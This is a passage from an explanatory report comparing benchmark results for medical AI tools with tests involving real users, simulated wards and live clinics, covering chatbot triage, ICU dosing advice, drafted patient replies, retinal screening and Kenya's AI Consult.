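| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Results with simulated patients did not predict how well real users named conditions. They weakly predicted how well users chose a course of action, and only the slope for GPT-4o was clearly above zero.

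Even a weak slope is somewhat informative here, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. A slope of 0.33 therefore means that people using GPT-4o succeeded about 33 percentage points more often on scenarios where simulated patients always succeeded than on those where they always failed. That difference might help a developer decide which scenarios to test with people first, but it would not help much in estimating how many people would choose wrongly, since real users of the same chatbot on the same scenario differed a great deal.

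The results were also a poor guide to which model to choose. Working alone, Command R+ named a relevant condition less often than the other two models. In conversations with users, it mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a stable ranking that a benchmark could have detected.

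### Paid participants with invented symptoms

Participants received £2.25 each and, like those in the customer service studies, had nothing at stake, so some may have made little effort. Real patients also know where it hurts without having to look it up. Both points suggest that real patients would leave out less information than the participants did.

The control group partly answers the objection that participants made little effort. Its members had the same pay and the same invented symptoms, yet they named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users. Low effort could explain this difference only if it did more harm in a conversation with a chatbot than in a web search. That is possible, because a search engine returns a full page about an illness even for a three-word query, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the user tells it.

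The participants' lack of fear and pain could bias the results in either direction. Someone with severe chest pain might describe it vividly, or might be too frightened to answer six questions. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed in this kind of test. They also note that all ten conditions were common, and that results could differ for rare illnesses.

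The study is good evidence that exam questions and simulated patients miss failures that appear with role-playing participants, but none of these three tests is live use. Nobody studied the same chatbots in people's homes, so the share of real-world failures that the experiment itself catches is unknown. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says the decisive test of such systems will be how they perform in real triage, the sorting of patients by urgency.

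In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior researcher on the study, compares testing with diverse, real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. Drug trials have a control group, which benchmarks usually lack. Without one, this experiment would have shown that people using chatbots often got things wrong, but not that they did no better than people using a search engine.

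### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The three models date from 2024, and current ones know far more medicine. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. More medical knowledge alone would not fix either loss of information in the conversations. A chatbot would also have to ask for what the user left out and make its best suggestion stand out.

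Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with real users and models from 2026. The closest is a Chinese randomised trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared laypeople using the DeepSeek chatbot with laypeople using a search engine, according to the trial listing by Veeva, a software company. Its results do not appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

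*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how newer models behave in the opening exchange, where much of the information went missing. The study tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that begin with a vague message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal.

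In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medication in its first reply. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first and advise later, no first reply gave self-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medication.

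The models were more careful than the figure of 9 out of 12 might suggest. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three useful questions, often alongside the advice, and the models corrected a patient's dangerous plan in eight of nine cases once the patient had stated it. Whether this is good enough depends on whether sick people read a long message to the end and answer the questions. Hua and colleagues could not measure that because their scripted and simulated patients always reply.

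### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A dispute about a newer product shows how much a test's result can depend on its format, even without users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They ran each case in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and whether the message included a comment that might sway the chatbot's judgement.

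Their most alarming result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 responses to four cases, which cover only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a later test on strokes and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

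The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency room now. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. A peer reviewer objected that real patients don't write like this and suggested allowing open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format because it made the answers easy to score consistently, but acknowledged it as a limitation. They argued that the error rate was probably a lower bound, since real patients would supply less complete information.

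In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six other models and varied the format. They rewrote the cases as a patient would write them, without changing the facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or in prose. Two language models then converted the prose answers into letters.

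| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

When the cases were worded in a patient's style, the under-triage rate was 50.0% for prose answers and 20.8% for single-letter answers. Every prose answer counted as under-triage fell into category C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A physician who reviewed two of them considered both safe. Across all the cases, 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and a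 single letter cannot express that kind of condition.

The format can also push results the other way. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, three models chose the letter for emergency care in 0%, 16% and 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. They now withdraw that as a general claim, and in their revised title they blame the format only in part. Because the models produced a new answer for each format, the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

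Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results also do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. They did not test the product, and they ran only one of the 16 variants of each case. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency cases, a rate not obviously different from the other models' 16.7%. Their criticism considerably weakens the 51.6% figure as an estimate of how often the product fails in use, but the actual rate remains unknown.

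Bean and colleagues' results are relevant to the lower-bound argument because their participants left out important information and did worse than the models alone. But a chatbot in a real conversation can ask for missing information, which the ChatGPT Health test did not allow. Measuring which effect is larger requires testing with people. As an intermediate step, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose conversations in which the patient's answers are scripted in advance. Hua and colleagues' scripts are similar, but most of them reveal each fact at a set point in the conversation, whatever the model asks.

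### From patients at home to people at work

These results apply fairly directly to agents that deal with patients or customers for an organisation, because those agents meet the same kind of user. A patient who asks a clinic's agent about ibuprofen may not know that it interacts with her warfarin. A tester who knows about the interaction could easily write her part so that she mentions the warfarin. A simulated clinic therefore needs laypeople who don't know the purpose of the test to play the patients, as well as real nurses to play the nurses.

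The results are much weaker evidence of how the nurses would do. Nurses know which symptoms to report and can often recognise a bad suggestion, so less information might be lost between them and the agent in either direction. But Bean and colleagues have no data on this, and practitioners can also misuse AI advice. The participants also had only one or two scenarios to get used to a chatbot, whereas a nurse who checks drafts every day could learn which mistakes the agent tends to make, but could also stop looking for them.

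## Intensive care doctors and an AI adviser in a mock ward

How often professionals catch bad advice is hard to study in live use, because researchers cannot ethically give a doctor dangerous advice about a real patient. They can give such advice in a simulated workplace, as Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, with 38 intensive care doctors in London.

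The doctors were treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to choose doses of fluids, given through a drip, and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for a given patient, so a benchmark would have no reliable answer key. In the experiment, doctors with the same information about a patient chose widely different doses.

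### How each case ran

Each doctor saw six patients, one at a time, in a hospital simulation suite. The patient was a manikin that the doctor could examine. The room also had a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart and a handover note. A member of the research team played the nurse and gave scripted answers to questions.

After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, such as how the AI expected a change of dose to affect the patient's risk of dying. The doctor answered the same questions again, then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. This last question comes closest to supervising an AI agent, which acts unless somebody intervenes.

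The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using an actual AI system. Each doctor saw six, two of which were unsafe because they involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested in a trial with new patients.

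In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the recommendation.

Writing the advice by hand let the researchers show the same errors to many doctors. The experiment therefore measures how well doctors check advice, not how often a real system would give unsafe advice. A developer would have to estimate that rate separately, for example in shadow mode.

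### What the doctors stopped

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion.

Festor and colleagues' abstract compares the 92% of unsafe recommendations that doctors either stopped or sought a senior opinion on with the 29% of safe recommendations that they stopped. This is misleading because the 29% leaves out requests for a senior opinion, which doctors made after 36% of safe recommendations. With those requests included, the figure for safe recommendations is between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped a recommendation and asked for a senior opinion.

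The 92% figure is also based on the assumption that the senior colleague would reject the unsafe advice. A request for help didn't always mean that the doctor had noticed a problem. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice, so the advice probably prompted some of the requests. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

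Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake either. Given how much the doctors' own doses varied, some may have preferred a different reasonable dose. The labels seem fairly sound. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports 93% agreement with the labels when other doctors tried the cases beforehand.

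A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. Vasopressor doses moved on average by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For scale, the initial doses of the 19 doctors in the companion paper differed from the group average by about 0.04. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a senior opinion, which would offer some protection if a senior colleague were available.

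The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones. In the unsafe cases, they did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to work out what was wrong.

This doesn't show that explanations are useless, because Nagendran and colleagues used the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they weren't designed to expose the error. The sample was also too small to rule out a difference in how much doctors looked at them. The eye-tracking is more informative about questionnaires. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

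The nurse persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior, to accept unsafe advice they had wanted to stop. The doctor's decision didn't change in 95% of the cases with a challenge. With so few doctors, the share who could be persuaded is plausibly anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Still, pressure from a colleague can lead to failures that testers could not have observed by running the AI alone.

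### The same rates with rarer errors

Suppose a hospital's system makes 10,000 recommendations and 1% of them are unsafe. If doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe recommendations and let 17 through. They would also stop 2,871 (29%) of the 9,900 safe ones. The table applies the same rates to systems with different shares of unsafe advice.

| Share of 10,000 recommendations that are unsafe | Unsafe ones let through | Safe ones stopped | Unsafe share of all those stopped |
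|---|---|---|---|
| One in three, as in the experiment | 567 | 1,933 | 59% |
| 10% | 170 | 2,610 | 24% |
| 1% | 17 | 2,871 | 3% |

In the experiment, most of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe. With the 1% system, only about one in 36 of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. Doctors seem unlikely to keep stopping nearly three in ten recommendations if so few of those are unsafe. They might abandon the system, or they might start accepting its advice more readily, especially since people tend to be less vigilant when errors are rare. If they stopped only half of the unsafe recommendations, 50 would get through instead of 17.

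Even if behaviour stayed the same, the estimates would be imprecise. Festor and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals correspond to 9 to 25 unsafe recommendations getting through and 2,079 to 3,663 safe ones being stopped.

Counting senior opinions would reduce the 17 to 8. But doctors would also want a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, which is 3,564 requests. Not all of these would be extra work, because the doctors asked about as often before seeing any advice. The reduction to 8 depends on a senior doctor being free to answer, which the experiment assumed.

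### Why a real ward could give different rates

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. A moderately excessive dose would be harder to spot, as would a missing warning in a drafted message to a patient.

The doctors also had no time pressure. They spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, according to Nagendran and colleagues, without the competing demands of a real intensive care unit. The procedure may have helped them too. They had to commit to a dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with, and the question about stopping the advice reminded them to check it. A hospital could build both steps into a real system, but if it didn't, the 83% would probably be too high.

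Each doctor made only one decision per patient, which could bias the results in either direction. In a real ward, a doctor who accepts a bad dose can see how the patient responds and correct it an hour later. But an error that builds up over several hours might never look as alarming as the ones in the experiment. Intensive care doctors also usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drugs to reach it, rather than prescribing hourly doses themselves.

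The results can depend heavily on the task, as an experiment with mammograms shows. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

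The share of bad advice was almost the same as in the mock ward, so it can't explain why the radiologists did so much worse. A wrong rating is probably harder to notice than a dangerous dose, and reading an image differs from treating a patient in many other ways. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that doctors in general catch 83% of bad advice, since that figure applies to these errors, presented in this way.

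### A chatbot in a simulated emergency

*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, in which time pressure was central. Twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis. Throughout the exercise they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, which had the latest treatment guidelines and could do calculations. The doctors were in charge and the chatbot only advised them, although the paper's subtitle says that AI is not ready to lead this kind of care.

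The chatbot could state the guidelines correctly, which is the sort of knowledge a benchmark tests, but the doctors found it unhelpful. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated it −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability, though +1.4 for novelty. In debriefings, they said it added to their mental workload. To get useful advice, the team had to collect precise, time-stamped measurements and enter them without mistakes. Somebody then had to read long answers, pick out the relevant parts and check them, just when the child needed the most attention.

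A benchmark would not reveal this problem, because it gives the model the data and nobody has to treat a patient while waiting for the answer. Monzani and colleagues also argue that a team able to supply all the data correctly probably already knows how to treat the condition. The chatbot could not determine whether an odd potassium reading reflected the patient's condition or a damaged blood sample.

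The evidence that the chatbot made care worse is much weaker. The exercise had no comparison group working without it, and Monzani and colleagues report no figures on the quality or speed of treatment. All the participants had also worked on Italy's guidelines for this condition, so they had less to gain from a guideline chatbot than most doctors would. A junior doctor working alone at night might have rated it differently. The exercise provides stronger evidence that such a tool should require less typing and give shorter answers.

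### A copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that avoids the typing by transcribing the conversation between doctor and patient. While they talk, it displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 consultations by voice from home. GPT-4o played the patients, using 40 cases that the researchers had chosen for being difficult to diagnose. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to be with or without the copilot. The doctor could give up to three diagnoses at the end, and could not look anything up or ask a colleague in either condition.

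| Result | With the copilot (140 consultations) | Without it (120 consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's three | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Average length | 364 seconds | 329 seconds |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 | 19 of 47 (suggestion hidden) |

After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimate that doctors were 12.3 percentage points more likely to include a correct diagnosis among their three with the copilot (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in their first diagnosis was not statistically significant.

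The last row of the table is the most useful for judging automation bias. When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. Some of these matches may not be due to the copilot's influence, because misleading symptoms can lead a doctor and a computer to the same wrong diagnosis. In the other consultations, where the copilot ran unseen, doctors independently made the same mistake 40% of the time when its leading suggestion was wrong.

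At that background rate, about 21 of the 51 doctors' diagnoses would have matched the wrong suggestion anyway, so showing it may have accounted for about 8 of the 29 matches. This estimate is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points has a confidence interval running from a decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8. The study therefore can't rule out either serious automation bias or no bias. Running the copilot unseen in the comparison group was a good design choice, and testers of other AI advisers could easily copy it.

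A benchmark using the same cases could have shown that the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations, but not how many of those errors would change a doctor's diagnosis or that consultations would take 11% longer. Asking the doctors for their opinions would not have revealed the possible automation bias either, since they rated the copilot 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction.

The benefit appeared to be concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 43.9 points higher with the copilot. In the easiest quarter, it was 7.7 points lower. As with the hardest and easiest customer service tasks, these figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without the copilot got a case wrong, and there were only about three such attempts per case. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as a hypothesis for further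 study.

The benefit may also be smaller in a real clinic, where doctors can consult guidelines and colleagues and most cases are easier. The copilot ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and GPT-4o also played the patient. Real patients, who may be vague, frightened or forgetful, could be harder for the copilot to interpret. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

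### How often clinical AI goes through simulation

Published tests of this kind are rare. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found 20 studies that evaluated AI systems for emergency departments. Only one used simulation before live use, while eight tested a system live or prospectively and seven relied only on past data.

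In that study, *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems* (Fujimori, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 14 doctors in Japan tried an alert for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. They used it online with written cases, not in a mock emergency department, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. A few worried that it might bias their decisions or fail unnoticed. In the interviews, doctors also made 14 comments that the alert would fit easily into existing work, but nobody had tried it during a shift. If a simulated workplace has to copy the setting as well as the cases, none of the 20 studies used one.

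One in 20 is a rough estimate of how rare simulation is. Saleem and colleagues' search ended in February 2025, so it would have missed the two 2026 simulations even if they had concerned emergency departments. They also counted published studies rather than products, so their count leaves out simulations that companies run privately.

Intensive care research has a similar gap between development and use. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from a search covering July 2020 to June 2024. Only 25 of them (2%) had put a model into a clinical environment. The review graded each study on a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA. The scale goes straight from validation on data from new settings to shadow mode, with no separate level for testing a model with clinicians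 in a simulation.

The imaginary adviser in the mock ward imitated a system based on reinforcement learning, which learns from past decisions and their outcomes. Berkhout and colleagues found 40 studies of such systems in intensive care and 30 of language models, but none in which either kind had become part of clinical work. As of June 2024, then, apparently no one had published a study of a comparable adviser in live use, so there were no real-world results against which to check how often the doctors in the mock ward stopped unsafe advice.

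## AI tools in working clinics, compared with their earlier tests

Three other medical tools do have results from both tests and live use: AI software that drafts replies to patients' messages, a system that screens retinal photographs in Thailand, and one that advises clinicians in Kenya. The two sets of results are hardest to compare for the drafted replies, because different teams studied different doctors and software. They are easiest to compare for the Kenyan tool, which one organisation tested, released, and later made available for a randomised trial.

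### Faulty drafts in a mock inbox

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly the test that the ibuprofen example calls for. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, and asked them to review, edit and "send" each reply. Four replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

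In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to measure whether doctors catch mistakes.

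These doctors did much worse than those in the mock intensive care ward, who said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses. The unsafe doses appeared on a screen as extreme numbers, whereas the two most dangerous drafts in the inbox read well but left something out. The estimates are also rough because there were only 20 doctors. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share of doctors who would miss it could plausibly be from 43% to 82%.

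Despite the missed errors, 95% of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors might miss an even larger share of errors in live use, where serious ones are presumably rarer than four in 18. But the miss rate alone doesn't show that drafts make care worse, because a doctor writing without a draft might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

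### What live inboxes can confirm

Every doctor in the mock inbox worked from the draft, but clinicians with real patients often don't. Researchers at New York University analysed more than 55,000 messages sent between October 2023 and August 2024. Over that period, the share of clinicians choosing to start from the draft rose from 12% to about 20%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A simulation can't predict how often doctors will ignore drafts at work if it gives them no reason to ignore one.

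Low adoption reduces the harm that missed errors can do. Suppose 1,000 drafts each contain a serious error. If clinicians based their replies on 20% of them and missed two thirds of the errors in those drafts, about 133 errors would reach patients, compared with about 667 if they used every draft. The real figure could be lower if clinicians tend to discard drafts that look wrong, or higher if drafts they read and discard still influence their replies.

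*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated messages or real ones with the identifying details removed. In the live pilots, many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

The savings are inconsistent partly because clinicians have to read the drafts. In the New York study, using a draft cut response times by about 7%, or 20 seconds. But drafts appeared even when clinicians didn't intend to use them, and the researchers estimated that reading them increased reading time by 135%. At that rate, a message that takes 30 seconds to read takes about 71 seconds with its draft. The length of the drafts is part of the problem. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records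 and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a live study, includes an example in which the doctor replaced a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply.

The hospital network did not allow live use of the models in the benchmark by Seegmiller and colleagues described earlier, according to their paper. The benchmark draws on 146,000 past patient messages with the replies that clinicians wrote. About 144,000 served as training data, and the three test sets contain 700 messages in total. Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes this work as a study of 146,000 conversations on a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies, so it is easy to mistake for much larger live evidence.

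Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce clinicians' editing by 25–26%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it, and these models are far from that. But part of the remaining editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than bad drafts. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24%.

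The Dartmouth data are more useful for judging whether Biro and colleagues planted realistic errors. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without special adaptation did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested adjusting her diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts similarly offered reassurance or generic advice when urgent questions were needed. Andre's doubt about whether planted faults resemble natural ones therefore seems less serious here.

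None of this establishes how many errors clinicians miss in live use. The live studies mostly record whether clinicians used a draft, how much they changed it and how long they took. To find missed errors, independent doctors would have to read the sent messages alongside the patients' records, which researchers rarely arrange. Until they do, the mock inbox provides better evidence on this question than the much larger live studies. Hospitals could also repeat the mock-inbox test with their own software and staff. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends a separate test inbox so that early versions are kept away from live records.

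### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Google's retinal screening system, an older and simpler tool, examines a photograph of the back of the eye for diabetic damage that can cause blindness if untreated. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. An international panel of retinal specialists decided the correct grades.

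All 25,326 images were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the test couldn't show how often a clinic would produce a photograph the system could not use. Testing on stored images also leaves out what has to happen before a usable image reaches the algorithm. The room must be dark enough, the nurse must have time to retake a blurred picture, and the internet connection must be good enough to upload the image.

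In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to study what happened when they used the system. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found that social and environmental conditions, which a comparison of grades does not capture, affected the algorithm's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

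The algorithm itself remained accurate in clinical use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results and referral advice in real time and identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Regional specialists also checked every image as a safeguard, so the study doesn't show what would happen if clinics relied on the system alone.

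In the same study, 31.5% of patients received a referral, for eye disease, low vision or an ungradable image. A referral can mean a long journey and a lost day's pay, even for someone with healthy eyes whose image was ungradable. An accuracy figure doesn't measure this burden or how many of the referred patients went.

A simulation with nurses probably would not have revealed the problems in advance if Google had run it in a dim room at its own offices with a fast connection. A rehearsal in the Thai clinics, using the clinics' own cameras to photograph volunteers' eyes, could have shown how many photographs were unusable and how long each upload took. Beede later gave similar advice, quoted in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, to evaluate such systems in real clinics before deploying them widely. But volunteers in a rehearsal would not have to decide whether to travel to a hospital.

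### Testing AI Consult before release

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read what the clinical officer types into the patient's record and comment on possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool and what happened when half of the clinicians got access. OpenAI paid for the study, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

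The original February 2024 version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically when the clinician finishes a section of the record. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

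Before releasing the automatic version, Penda's clinical quality and IT staff used it extensively and tried to make it fail. This was not a full mock clinic, but it revealed several problems that a benchmark would have missed:

- Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward.
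- Acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of a half-written note, which could produce an endless series of pop-ups.
- The tool raised red alerts about missing details of the patient's history that Penda's clinicians don't normally record.
- Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

Penda fixed all of these, so they don't appear in any count of live failures.

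Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its fast responses, since even excellent advice is of little use once the clinician has moved on. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3, but a slower model with twice the score could easily be worse in this job.

### What changed once clinicians used it

When Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic, they found that AI Consult responded much more slowly when many clinicians used it at once, which testing had not revealed. Its advice was no longer timely. Engineers rewrote parts of the software and brought the average response time under three seconds. The staff also found that some clinicians wrote up their notes late, so their patients might already be collecting medicine when AI Consult first received the prescription. Penda coached these clinicians to type their notes during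 the visit.

The most serious problem was that clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda could measure this well because it also ran AI Consult in shadow mode for clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts advising the clinician to give oxygen and recheck the infant's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably.

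Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also started to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it remained at 45–50% for clinicians without the tool.

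Korom and colleagues measured errors by having 108 doctors rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
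| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the first month, it was unclear whether the tool reduced errors in diagnosis or treatment. The later figures correspond to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, a large effect for a tool that costs a few cents per patient. The improvement over time is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Penda had also made the software faster in the meantime, so any improvement may not be due entirely to coaching.

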